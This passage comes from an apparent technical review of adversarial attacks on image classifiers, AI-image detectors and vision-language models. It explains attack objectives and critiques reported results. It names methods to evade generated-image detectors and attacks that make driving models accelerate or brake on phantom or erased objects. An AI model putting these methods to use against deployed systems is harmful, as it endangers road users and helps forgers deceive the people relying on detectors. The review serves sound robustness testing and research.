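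Luo and colleagues chart each score as a share of the sum of all scores. In the example, this gives 80% for smile and 20% for age, but scores of 0.04 and 0.01 would give the same percentages. The charts can therefore rank attributes within one model, but they cannot show which of two models is more fragile. By this ranking, a classifier of perceived gender was most sensitive to lipstick and beards, and two facial landmark detectors were most sensitive to moustaches and eyeglasses.

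SIA changes both attributes and pixels, so the researchers tested each type of change separately on four classifiers to see which caused the errors. The table gives success rates with pixel changes limited to 1.5/255.

| What the attack changes | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a redraw | 0.02% | 3.49% | 0.15% | 3.32% |
| Pixels | 1.83% | 13.58% | 6.10% | 12.51% |
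| Attributes | 32.67% | 83.59% | 90.90% | 67.97% |
| Both | 68.20% | 90.51% | 90.38% | 87.08% |

Redrawing the images without changing their attributes caused few errors. Attribute changes caused most of the errors, except in the eyeglasses classifier, where adding pixel changes doubled the attack's success rate. The edits were small, since 200 steps of 0.25/255 can move an attribute by at most about a fifth of its range.

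Some of these successes may not be classifier errors. The attack barely changes the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect, because changing it would change the correct answer. But AttGAN has no goatee control here, only controls for beards and moustaches. Unless the attack also kept those nearly fixed, some faces may really have gained or lost a goatee.

### Retraining on the edited faces

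Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the eyeglasses classifier on 30,000 images from one attack at a time, at the 1.5/255 limit. The table gives its accuracy on 10,000 new faces.

| Test | No retraining | Trained on PGD | Trained on Joshi-style edits | Trained on SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 99.63% | 99.54% | 99.51% | 99.52% |
| PGD, 1.5/255 | 50.63% | 81.98% | 16.52% | 86.90% |
| SIA, 1.5/255 | 12.59% | 27.90% | 74.01% | 67.07% |
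| SIA, 4/255 | 4.56% | 10.85% | 10.55% | 12.57% |

Training on SIA images raised accuracy against SIA from 12.59% to 67.07%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training on edits made with Joshi and colleagues' method gave even higher accuracy against SIA at that limit, but left the classifier much weaker against PGD than before. SIA training protected against both attacks, probably because its images contain attribute and pixel changes.

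The protection hardly extended to stronger attacks. At 4/255, the classifier trained on SIA kept only 12.57% accuracy. The starting accuracy of 12.59% under SIA also doesn't match the earlier success rate of 68.20%, which implies about 32% accuracy. The PGD results from the two tests agree closely, so the retraining test may have used a stronger version of SIA.

SIA images also helped when one kind of face was rare in the training set. When only 1% of the training faces had eyeglasses, adding SIA images raised accuracy on a balanced test from 90.20% to 94.28%. For bangs, accuracy rose from 62.68% to 70.14%. The gains were much smaller for classifiers that started from pretrained weights.

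### Inserting describable features

Some of the features that fool a classifier are not on any list of attributes chosen in advance. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, let the attack find them. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, draws a patch that covers one-sixteenth of the picture, and the attack adjusts the generator's internal activity by δ:

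$$\min_{\delta}\; \underset{x,\,t,\,l}{\text{average}}\;\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + R\Big]$$

The function A places the patch on picture x at location l and applies a transformation t. C is the classifier, L is the loss for the target label, and R penalizes fine, noisy patterns. Because one patch has to work across many pictures, locations and transformations, it can't depend on the details of a single picture. Optional terms in R make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class.

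Patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained colourful circles. This suggested that the network associates the combination of a bee and coloured balls with flies, but the generator might also have hidden a less visible pattern in the patch. To test this, the researchers pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels to fool the network, so a hidden adversarial pattern can't explain the error.

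The published examples don't show how often this works. For most of the label pairs, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures and showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which confidence in the target label rose most. A fuller test would include the results for all 50 photographs and for other objects of the same size pasted in the same place. Covering part of a bee could lower any classifier's confidence in "bee", although that would hardly explain 97% confidence in "fly".

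The generated patches also worked when printed. The researchers chose the best ten of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects. The average confidence in the target label was 31%, but it varied widely. Shrunken photographs of the target class, used as patches in digital tests, produced an average confidence of only 0.24%.

### Edits with diffusion models

The generators in these attacks date from 2017 and 2018, and diffusion models have since become the usual choice for new work. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. To edit an existing photograph, DDIM inversion first estimates the noise from which the model would reproduce it. The model then generates a new picture from that noise, with a change to its text prompt or its internal activations.

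Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list 18 papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. One common design inverts the photograph, alters the result using the classifier's gradient, and then has the diffusion model redraw it. Another adds the classifier's gradient to each noise-removal step. Neither design requires the changes to stay within a named attribute, so a realistic result can contain many small changes chosen by the search, as SemanticAdv's pictures do. But one method in the survey optimizes several semantic attributes in a deep layer of the diffusion model, which is closer to the attribute searches on faces.

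Attribute edits can also test a model without searching for its weaknesses. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, built a benchmark in this way:

1. A vision-language model describes a real photograph, for example as a white horse on grass.
2. A language model changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour, material, weather or style.
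3. A diffusion model redraws the photograph to match, while a mask and a second network called ControlNet keep the outlines in place.
4. An automatic filter removes poor pictures, and a separate segmentation model marks faulty regions to leave out of the test.

To change an object's size or position, the program rescales or moves the object and fills in the background behind it. Because the program sets the object's new size and position, nobody has to label the new pictures by hand.

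Among 13 segmentation models, the newer ones that accept class names as text were no more robust to changes in size and position than those with a fixed list of classes. Two common training methods, CutOut and CutMix, gave limited help against changes in appearance, while adding images from the benchmark's own generator to the training data improved robustness. These results are for typical edits, and a search for the worst edit would probably produce more errors.

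Yin and colleagues call unwanted changes outside the target "edits leakage". For example, changing a horse's colour may also alter the surrounding grass, and a segmentation model can fail because of the altered grass. An earlier version of their method used a mask to confine the edit, but the mask couldn't correct the diffusion model when the model focused on the wrong part of the object. The new version also steers each noise-removal step towards the masked area.

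Filtering may also make every tested model look more robust than it is, because the benchmark may leave out a difficult but valid region when the separate segmentation model fails on it. People could check a sample of the excluded regions to see how often this happens. For a change of colour or material, a tester can also restore the original pixels everywhere outside the object and run the model again. If the error disappears, leakage of the edit beyond the object probably caused it, unless the copying left a visible seam.

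## Suppressing and amplifying features inside a classifier

An attacker can also attack a network's internal features instead of its final scores. The attacker picks a middle layer and searches for an image that weakens some features there and strengthens others. The attacker still changes only pixels, usually within a norm limit, and works on a surrogate model, hoping the image also fools the target model.

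The argument for attacking a middle layer is that networks have more in common there than at the output. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may have different designs, but both need features that respond to things like fur or wheels. An attack that damages these shared features should transfer better than an attack on the output, which can succeed by exploiting any quirk of the surrogate. That may be why Carlini and Wagner's pictures transferred so poorly in the EdgeFool tests.

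But networks share only some of their features. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier evidence that different networks rely on different regions of a picture, especially if they are adversarially trained. An attacker therefore needs a way to tell shared features from those specific to the surrogate.

### Disturbing every layer

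Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, found that attacks on the output leave much of the network's internal activity intact. They altered a picture with PGD and then used feature inversion, which searches for a picture that would produce a given pattern of activity. The result looked much like the original picture, which showed that the deeper layers still contained most of the information about it even though PGD had changed the label.

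Their Feature Disruptive Attack, or FDA, tries to destroy that information. At each location in a layer, it assumes that features with above-average activity in the original picture support the current answer. For every layer i, the attack raises

$$L_i = \log\big\|\text{features that started below average}\big\| - \log\big\|\text{features that started above average}\big\|$$

and adds up the results over all layers. Strong features fade and weak ones grow. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that not every strong feature supports the answer, but they found the rule good enough in practice.

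They also proposed two measures that help separate suppression from promotion. The first is the old label's rank after the attack, which is a large number if the attack suppressed the original answer. The second is the new label's rank before the attack, which is a large number if the attack promoted an unlikely answer. The table gives averages for attacks on Inception-v3, which has about 1,000 labels, with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

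| Attack | Label changed | New rank of old label | Old rank of new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the original label | 99.2% | 525 | 62 |
| PGD towards the least likely label | 89.1% | 92 | 599 |
| FDA | 99.8% | 669 | 550 |

Each version of PGD did well on one measure and much worse on the other. FDA did well on both, even though its objective doesn't use labels.

FDA also disrupted Show-and-Tell, a program that writes captions for pictures, without having access to it. Show-and-Tell started from Inception-v3 and was trained for 2 million more steps. Pictures altered using only the original Inception-v3 cut its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, from 103 to 4.9. PGD cut it to about 48, and pure noise in place of a picture scored 2.8. This is an easier test than transfer to an unrelated network, because Show-and-Tell inherited its features from Inception-v3.

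### Scoring features by their effect on the answer

A feature's strength says little about how much it matters to the answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, therefore give every feature in one middle layer a score before they change anything. Their attack, FIA, has four steps:

1. It makes 30 copies of the picture and blacks out a random 30% of the pixels in each.
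2. For each copy, it computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to every feature in the layer.
3. It combines the gradients into one score Δ<sub>j</sub> for each feature j. Features of the object should get similar gradients in every copy, while the surrogate's quirks should vary and largely cancel out.
4. It changes the original picture, within an L∞ limit of 16/255, to minimize the sum of score times activation.

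If f<sub>j</sub>(x′) is the activation of feature j in the altered picture, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \sum_j \Delta_j\, f_j(x') \qquad \text{with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attack suppresses features with positive scores, which support the true label, and amplifies features with negative scores, which oppose it.

| Feature | Score | Activation before | Activation after | Product before | Product after |
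|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | | | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The sum falls by 1.0, with 0.6 from lowering feature 1 and 0.4 from raising feature 2. Both changes reduce the evidence for the correct answer, so both are suppression in the sense used here, although papers on these attacks often describe the second as amplifying or promoting a harmful feature. FIA's objective does not favour any particular wrong class, so which one the model predicts is a side effect.

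Cruder rules can fail on this same example. An earlier attack, NRDM, moves the features as far as possible from their original values in any direction. The change in the table has an L2 size of 1.41. Changing the activations to 3, 0 and 3 has the same L2 size, but it raises the sum to 2.1 and strengthens the right answer. FDA's rule would compare each activation with the average, 2. It would lower feature 3, which hardly affects the answer, and ignore feature 1, which matters most.

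Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three objectives to test what the scores contribute. One distorted the features without any scores, another used scores from the original picture alone, and the last used scores averaged over the altered copies. The averaged scores gave the best transfer by a large margin in every case. This result supports averaging the scores but doesn't separate the effect of lowering features from that of raising them. A tester could separate the two effects by running FIA once with the negative scores set to zero and once with the positive scores set to zero.

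### Better scores

The gradient with respect to an important feature can be zero when the network's output is saturated, meaning that small changes to the feature no longer affect the output. Suppose the output equals a feature's activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, although removing the feature would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, avoid this by averaging the gradient over a series of pictures that runs from solid black to the original. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1, the whole output. Their attack, NAA, gives feature j the attribution

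$$A_j \approx (y_j - y'_j) \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m)$$

where y<sub>j</sub> is the activation for the original picture, y′<sub>j</sub> the activation for the black one, F the classifier's output and x<sub>m</sub> one of the n pictures in the series.

The exact attributions add up to the output if the output for a black picture is close to zero. Computing them would take nearly a million gradient operations for each picture in the series, so NAA uses this shortcut. It assumes that, along the series, the gradients in the layers before the chosen one don't vary together with those in the layers after it. This assumption may fail because the same pictures produce both sets of gradients. If it does, the quick attributions may not add up exactly to the output.

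NAA also weights supporting and opposing features separately. In its simplest form, the attack minimizes

$$\sum_{A_j \ge 0} A_j \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} |A_j|$$

Zhang, Wu and colleagues introduced the weight γ to study which kind of feature matters more for transfer. If the products in the earlier table are the attributions, the sum falls from 1.1 to 0.1 when γ is 1, as before. When γ is 0, only the supporting features count, and the sum falls from 1.5 to 0.9. When γ is 2, it falls from 0.7 to −0.7, mostly from raising feature 2.

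A tester can therefore compare the two halves of the attack directly by varying γ and keeping everything else fixed. But even with γ at 0, the attack may raise opposing features as a side effect, since the same pixels affect many features, so the tester should record how both groups changed.

The scores in FIA and NAA have another weakness, because both attacks work them out from the original picture and then keep them fixed while the picture changes. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, update the scores at every step. Their attack, FMAA, multiplies the old scores by λ and adds new ones computed from the current picture:

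$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda\,\beta_t + \frac{\text{new gradient}}{\|\text{new gradient}\|_1}$$

When λ is 0, the attack discards all earlier scores. Values between 1.0 and 1.5 gave the best transfer, and the main tests used 1.1.

The signs in FMAA's published formulas may be wrong, which matters for anyone reimplementing it. The formulas compute the scores from the loss and then minimize score times activation, which would help the classifier. The attack makes sense if the scores come from the true class's logit, as in FIA.

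### How much transfer improves

He et al. compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives success rates for two surrogates. MIM is the momentum version of FGSM and attacks the output.

| Attack | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 | VGG16 to Inception-v4 | VGG16 to ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 42.5% | 32.8% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
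| NRDM | 52.6% | 39.7% | 77.5% | 73.8% |
| FDA | 46.8% | 32.2% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| FIA | 80.2% | 67.5% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| FMAA | 90.7% | 77.9% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

Targeting internal features does not by itself make an attack transfer better. With VGG16 as the surrogate, NRDM and FDA, which target internal features, transferred less well than MIM. Only attacks that scored features by their effect on the classifier's output produced large gains.

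The FDA row probably understates the attack's strength. In these results, FDA fooled its own surrogate, Inception-v3, on only 74.4% of pictures, compared with 99.8% in the original tests at a quarter of the perturbation limit. FDA was meant to disturb every layer, but Wang, Guo and colleagues ran it on a single layer in their own comparison, and He and colleagues may have done the same.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FMAA's average success rate was 86.2%, including attacks on the surrogate itself. Over the eight other ordinary networks, the average was 84.5%, compared with 74.5% for FIA. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, since FMAA averages over 30 copies at each of ten steps. It needs about 310 gradient computations per picture, while FIA needs about 40.

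NAA's advantage over FIA was greatest on adversarially trained networks. In tests by Zhang, Wu and colleagues with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA's success rate was 2 to 6 percentage points higher than FIA's on three ordinary networks and 8 to 14 points higher on five adversarially trained ones. Both attacks still failed on most images against one of those five, an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet, where NAA succeeded 31.5% of the time and FIA 20.0%.

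Results from different papers are hard to compare. The three papers report success rates of 23.5%, 20.0% and 26.2% for FIA attacks from Inception-v3 on that same Inception-ResNet. These differences are about as large as some of the gains the papers claim, so a tester should rerun rival attacks under the same set-up.

### Laying one class over another

FIA and its successors weaken a classifier's support for the correct class without choosing which wrong class replaces it. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes the Robust Feature Coverage Attack (RFCoA), which also adds features of a chosen class. RFCoA relies on robust features, which, unlike non-robust ones, still predict the class after noise is added to the image.

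The attack edits pictures through an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder:

1. It encodes a picture of the target class and adjusts the code until three surrogates recognize the redrawn picture despite added noise. The result is f<sub>t</sub>.
2. It encodes the original picture as f<sub>c</sub> and uses gradients to build a map S of the parts of the code that matter most to the surrogates. Multiplying f<sub>c</sub> by 1 − S weakens those parts.
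3. It adds the target features with adjustable weights α and redraws the picture from the combined code.
4. It learns a mask m that restores the original pixels wherever the change isn't needed.

With D as the decoder and x<sub>c</sub> as the original picture, the result is

$$x' = m \odot D\big(\alpha \odot f_t + (1-S)\odot f_c\big) + (1-m)\odot x_c$$

The search combines promotion and suppression by raising the surrogates' evidence for the target class and lowering it for the original class. As written, though, the formula for S also weakens unimportant features. It applies a sigmoid to each gradient's magnitude, which can't be negative, so S is always at least 0.5. Every part of the original code therefore loses at least half its strength, even parts that have no effect on the answer.

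Wang, Chou and colleagues tested 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures on screen. They also printed 100 of them on 10-centimetre squares of paper and photographed each from 10 centimetres away. The table gives the share of pictures that a model assigned to the chosen class, and includes CleanSheet, a rival attack, for comparison.

| Classifier | RFCoA, digital | RFCoA, printed | CleanSheet, digital | CleanSheet, printed |
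|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 100% | 87% | 84% | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 59% | 38% | 51% | 22% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 65% | 60% | 33% | 19% |
| VGG19 | 96% | 67% | 89% | 35% |

VGG19's high rate is weak evidence that RFCoA transfers to new designs, because VGG19 is closely related to VGG16, one of the surrogate models. RFCoA's main advantage is that it still works when printed. On average, printed pictures fooled non-surrogate models 44% of the time from 10 centimetres and 38% from 20 centimetres. At an angle of 45 degrees, the rate dropped to 22%.

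The attack also kept an average success rate above 50% against surrogates protected by adversarial training or DiffPure. The paper's explanation is that these defences target fragile patterns, while RFCoA adds features that the protected models still need to recognize the target class.

That explanation raises a problem for the test, because people can see these features too. If the attack draws enough of a dog over a cat, a model that outputs "dog" may be correctly detecting what is in the picture. The paper's similarity measures, SSIM and LPIPS, can't show whether this has happened, so people should label the altered pictures without seeing the originals. A tester could also blend an ordinary photograph of the target class into each picture through the same mask, to see how much the search contributes.

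Wang, Chou and colleagues also tested 100 of the pictures on two vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. The answers mentioned the target class 32% to 44% of the time. Adding the name of the target class or related words to the prompt raised this to 50% to 65%, but a model that merely repeated a word from the prompt would also count as a success.

### Fooling detectors of AI-generated images

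Feature scores can also guide attacks on detectors that distinguish real photographs from generated pictures. Real and generated pictures often differ in their spatial frequencies, so Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) compute the scores in two ways in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*. Their attack, DuFIA, averages gradients over copies of the picture that range from nearly black to full brightness, much as NAA does. It also takes the gradient from a copy whose frequencies are randomly raised or lowered, then averages the two sets of scores. The scores come from the detector's loss, so the attack maximizes score times activation instead of minimizing it.

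Zhu and colleagues used one detector, UnivFD, to make all the altered pictures, with a limit of 8/255, and tested them on five other detectors. The table gives each detector's average accuracy.

| Detector | No attack | MI-FGSM | FIA | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (surrogate) | 80.2% | 21.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| DRCT | 76.7% | 51.7% | 40.4% | 37.6% |
| RINE | 86.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 37.7% |
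| Cozz | 67.7% | 50.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| Corvi | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| Rajan | 59.9% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Every target except the surrogate is least accurate under DuFIA, but DuFIA's lead over MI-FGSM (also called MIM) is large only on DRCT and is less than two percentage points on the other four. Before any attack, Corvi and Rajan were not far above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so they could hardly get much worse.

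The gain from combining the two kinds of score is also small. On pictures from the generator CycleGAN, the five target detectors averaged 43.5% accuracy when the attack used scores from the unaltered picture. Scores from the brightness copies lowered this to 40.3%, scores from the frequency copy to 40.1%, and both together to 39.3%.

DuFIA had a clearer advantage after JPEG compression. At quality 60, RINE's accuracy on the same CycleGAN pictures was 44.5% against DuFIA and 56.3% against MI-FGSM. The most useful figure for assessing a detector would be the share of generated pictures that pass as real. Overall accuracy is also lowered by real photographs that the detector calls fake, and those errors wouldn't help a forger.

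### Vision transformers

FDA, FIA, NAA and FMAA were tested mainly on convolutional networks. Vision transformers give an attacker more kinds of feature to choose from. For each image patch, an attention layer computes a query and a key, which determine how much the patches influence one another, and a value, which carries the information they exchange. The layer then combines these into an output called a token.

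*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) uses a surrogate transformer trained without human labels and treats its queries, keys, values and tokens as separate targets. The paper argues that queries and keys are better targets than tokens because they relate more directly to the input and contain less noise. V-Attack, which targets models that combine vision and language, changes the values instead.

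Attacks may also transfer between the two designs, though the evidence is mixed. *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (Ma, 2023) reports that an attack guided by integrated gradients, the kind of averaging NAA builds on, transferred well across transformers and convolutional networks. DuFIA, which used the fifth block for transformer-based models, had more mixed results. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks transferred poorly between convolutional detectors and detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text.

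### The choice of surrogate and layer

The choice of surrogate can affect transfer more than the choice of attack. In the comparison by He and colleagues, plain MIM with VGG16 fooled Inception-v4 more often than FIA did with Inception-v3. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that simpler networks make better surrogates if they are about as accurate, because a larger network gives the search more ways to overfit to it. AlexNet's lower accuracy may explain why EdgeFool images made on it transferred poorly to ResNet-50.

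How well an attack transfers also depends on the layer it uses, and both FIA and FMAA transferred best from the middle of the network. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that early layers haven't yet formed features specific to a class, while late layers are too specific to one network. The middle still covers several layers, and the FIA and FMAA papers use different ones in Inception-v3.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tried several middle layers and kept the one that worked best. They also blacked out 30% of the pixels for attacks on ordinary networks but 10% for attacks on defended ones. Real attackers may not know whether the target has a defence, and they can't tune the attack on a model they can't query. A fair test would choose these settings on one group of networks and report success on another.

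Even with good settings, the scoring method has a large effect. *DANAA* (2023) reports that how well an attack transfers to other models depends heavily on how it estimates each feature's importance, and replaces NAA's straight path of images with a curved, adversarial one. If two reasonable methods score the same feature very differently, neither score is strong evidence of what the feature does.

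### Can anyone name the feature?

None of these scores shows what a feature represents. Wang, Guo and colleagues claim that FIA damages "object-aware" features, and they support this with heat maps in which the network's attention moves away from the object. A heat map shows where the network responds, but not whether it responds to stripes, an outline or something people have no word for. Szegedy and colleagues' early test with random mixtures of units is another reason not to treat each feature as an attribute.

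A tester who wants to connect the two can start by applying network dissection to the features with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues used this method to match units with labelled concepts. If one of the features seems to respond to stripes, the tester should fade the stripes in the picture itself and check whether the feature's activity and the true class's logit both fall. Fading another attribute by a similar amount provides a control. If the feature reacts just as strongly to the control, "stripes" is the wrong name for it, even if changing the feature reliably fools the classifier.

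## Testing models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model reads a picture together with a question or an instruction and answers in free text. It has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker has no single logit to lower or raise. If an attack makes the model describe a street as a plate of fruit, a reader would notice at once, and a program that steers a car would probably reject the answer. A more demanding test is whether an attack can change one object or attribute in the answer while the rest stays correct. For every picture, the tester then needs to measure whether the chosen item changed and how much of the rest stayed correct.

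### Patches, attention and values

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder, often the vision transformer from CLIP, turns the image into a list of tokens. A small connecting network converts those tokens into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often reuse a public encoder unchanged, so an attacker may have a copy of it even if the rest of the model is secret.

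One common version of CLIP cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. It adds one extra token, the class token, which summarizes the whole picture. In each attention layer, patch i collects information from every patch j:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here v<sub>j</sub> is the value vector of patch j, and the weights a<sub>ij</sub>, which are computed from the queries and keys, add up to one. If a patch on a dog has weights of 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the grass and 0.1 on the sky, 40% of its weight is outside the dog. After many such layers, the final features of the dog patch describe both the dog and much of its surroundings. An attack that changes those features is likely to disturb the surroundings too.

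### Changing one object with V-Attack

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, attribute the poor precision of earlier attacks to this mixing. They found that a few entries dominated CLIP's patch features and were also strong in the class token, which suggests that these entries carry information about the whole picture. The value vectors in the last attention layer had no such peaks and matched words better. In one picture, the highest similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for the value vectors and 0.22 for the patch features. The value vectors are still partly mixed, because all the earlier layers have already passed information between patches.

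The attack works on three CLIP surrogates at once:

1. It takes the values from the last layer and passes them through one more attention step to sharpen them.
2. It compares each value with the source word, such as "dog", and selects those whose similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.
3. It changes the pixels, within an L∞ limit of 16/255, to move the selected values away from the source word and towards a target word, such as "cat".

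If I is the set of selected patches, the attack maximizes, for each surrogate,

$$\sum_{i \in I} \big[\,\text{sim}(v_i, \text{target}) - \text{sim}(v_i, \text{source})\,\big]$$

The objective has one term that promotes the new object and another that suppresses the old one. Nie and colleagues did not test the two terms separately, but a tester could by dropping one of them.

*V-Attack*, a CVPR 2026 conference paper, used 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. GPT-4o picked the main object in each, chose a replacement and wrote three questions about the object without naming it. GPT-4o also scored the answers, using a rule given in the paper's supplement. An answer scores 0 if it names only the original object, 1 if it names only the replacement, and 0.5 in every other case. The table compares V-Attack with M-Attack, the strongest of the six other attacks tested, which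 also uses several surrogates and random crops but doesn't single out one object.

| Target model | M-Attack, captions | V-Attack, captions | M-Attack, questions | V-Attack, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.370 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
| InternVL | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.409 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.483 | 0.560 | 0.398 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.668 | 0.475 | 0.597 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.411 | 0.560 |

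The paper's headline gain of 36% matches the average for questions. For captions the gain is 26%.

An answer that names neither object still scores half a point, so these scores are not success rates in the usual sense. An average of 0.56 could mean that 56% of answers named the target and the rest named the original, or that 12% named the target and 88% were vague or confused. For one picture of a teddy bear, the model's answer of "a bowl of pasta" scored half a point. The weakest rival attacks averaged below 0.05, so the model's ordinary vagueness probably adds little to the scores, but an attack can make answers vague without making the model name the target. Reporting the shares of 0, 0.5 and 1 separately would show which explanation is right.

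V-Attack targets one object, but its scoring also doesn't measure whether the rest of the description stayed correct. Even when the caption changes, the model's answers to questions may not. For one picture of bananas, the model's caption mentioned a cut apple, but when asked what kind of fruit was on the table, the model answered that there were several bananas.

The evidence for attacking the values is better. Nie and colleagues compared V-Attack with a control that differed only in changing the patch features instead, and V-Attack scored higher on every model they tested. Selecting the right patches also mattered. Without that step, V-Attack's score for questions on DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

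The choice of surrogate had a large effect on the results, as it did with ordinary classifiers. With LLaVA's own encoder as the only surrogate, the attack's caption score was 0.554 on LLaVA but 0.210 on DeepSeek-VL. On newer commercial models, the full attack's caption scores ranged from 0.263 for Claude 4 to 0.589 for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. JPEG compression at quality 75 did not weaken the attack on LLaVA's captions, and a slight blur lowered the score only from 0.504 to 0.417.

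### Removing an object or adding one

*ADVEDM* (2025) measures both what an attack changes and what it leaves unchanged, and it has separate attacks for removal and addition. This makes it the clearest current comparison of weakening and strengthening in these models. It targets models that plan actions for cars and robot arms, and it assumes the attacker has a copy of the vision encoder but not the language model.

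The removal attack has three goals, and the search balances them:

- It moves the class token away from the name of the object, so that the summary of the picture no longer contains it.
- It finds the 20% of patches that best match the object's name and makes their features resemble those of blacked-out patches.
- It keeps the attention-weighted features of all other patches close to their original values. This is the preserving term.

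The addition attack uses a small generated picture of the new object. It chooses a 100-by-100-pixel area of background, makes the features there resemble those of the new object, and moves the class token halfway towards that object. It also increases the attention on this area, because the encoder would otherwise largely ignore background. The preserving term covers the rest of the image. Both attacks limit the change to 8/255. The formulas use the L2 norm for this limit, but an L2 change that small would be almost nothing, so the limit is presumably L∞.

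An example from a driving test shows why it matters whether an attack preserves the rest of the scene. The original picture contained a green light and a truck ahead, and the model's decision was to keep a safe distance. After an earlier type of attack, the model described a plate of fruit and a cat and gave no decision. After the removal attack, it still reported the green light but described the lane as empty, and its decision was to accelerate. After the addition attack, it reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, and its decision was to brake.

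The description test used 1,000 COCO pictures and five models. A language model listed the objects named in the descriptions before and after the attack, and the preservation rate is the share of objects on the first list that also appeared on the second. In the driving and robot tests, an attack succeeded when the model made the decision that would be right if the object had really disappeared or appeared.

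| Measure | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: attack success | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Descriptions: objects preserved | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Driving, Dolphins pictures: attack success | 74.5% | 71.5% |
| Driving, DriveLM pictures: attack success | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Robot arm: attack success | 68.8% | 64.5% |

Three earlier attacks changed the descriptions slightly more often on average, at 74% to 85%, but they preserved fewer than 20% of the objects and produced the intended driving decision less than 20% of the time. In a smaller test, leaving out the preserving term lowered the preservation rate to about 35% for removal and 40% for addition. Much of the preservation therefore comes from that term.

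On all five models in the description test, removal succeeded more often than addition, but addition preserved more. Both differences are modest, and the test's counting method may explain part of each.

Removal has an easier test for success than addition, because the description only has to leave the target out. The target was a random object in the picture, and models often omit minor objects even without an attack. They would rarely invent the exact object an addition attack tries to insert. Measuring how often descriptions of the unaltered images already omit the target would show how much of the 76.8% the attack caused.

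The preservation rate has the opposite bias. If a description names five objects and the attack removes one perfectly, the published formula gives four out of five, or 80%, while a perfect addition scores 100%. With a success rate of 76.8%, this penalty would exceed the five-point gap in the table unless the average description named more than about 15 objects. The formula should leave the target out of both lists. The preservation rate also needs a baseline from harmless noise of the same size, because a model may name different objects after any change to the picture.

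The gap in success between removal and addition grew when the attacker had no copy of the target's encoder. With four surrogates and a limit of 16/255, the removal attack succeeded on 57.7% of pictures across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and preserved 70.0% of the objects. *ADVEDM* reports that success fell by about 20 points for removal and 30 for addition, which puts addition at roughly 40%. Erasing a familiar object may transfer more easily because any damage to its features helps, while adding an object requires producing the right features in an encoder the attacker has never seen. Removal's easier definition of success could also explain some of the gap.

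All these attacks alter the digital picture after the camera has taken it, so an attacker would have to intercept the picture on its way to the model. This limits what the results show about objects placed in a real street.

### A retest on newer models

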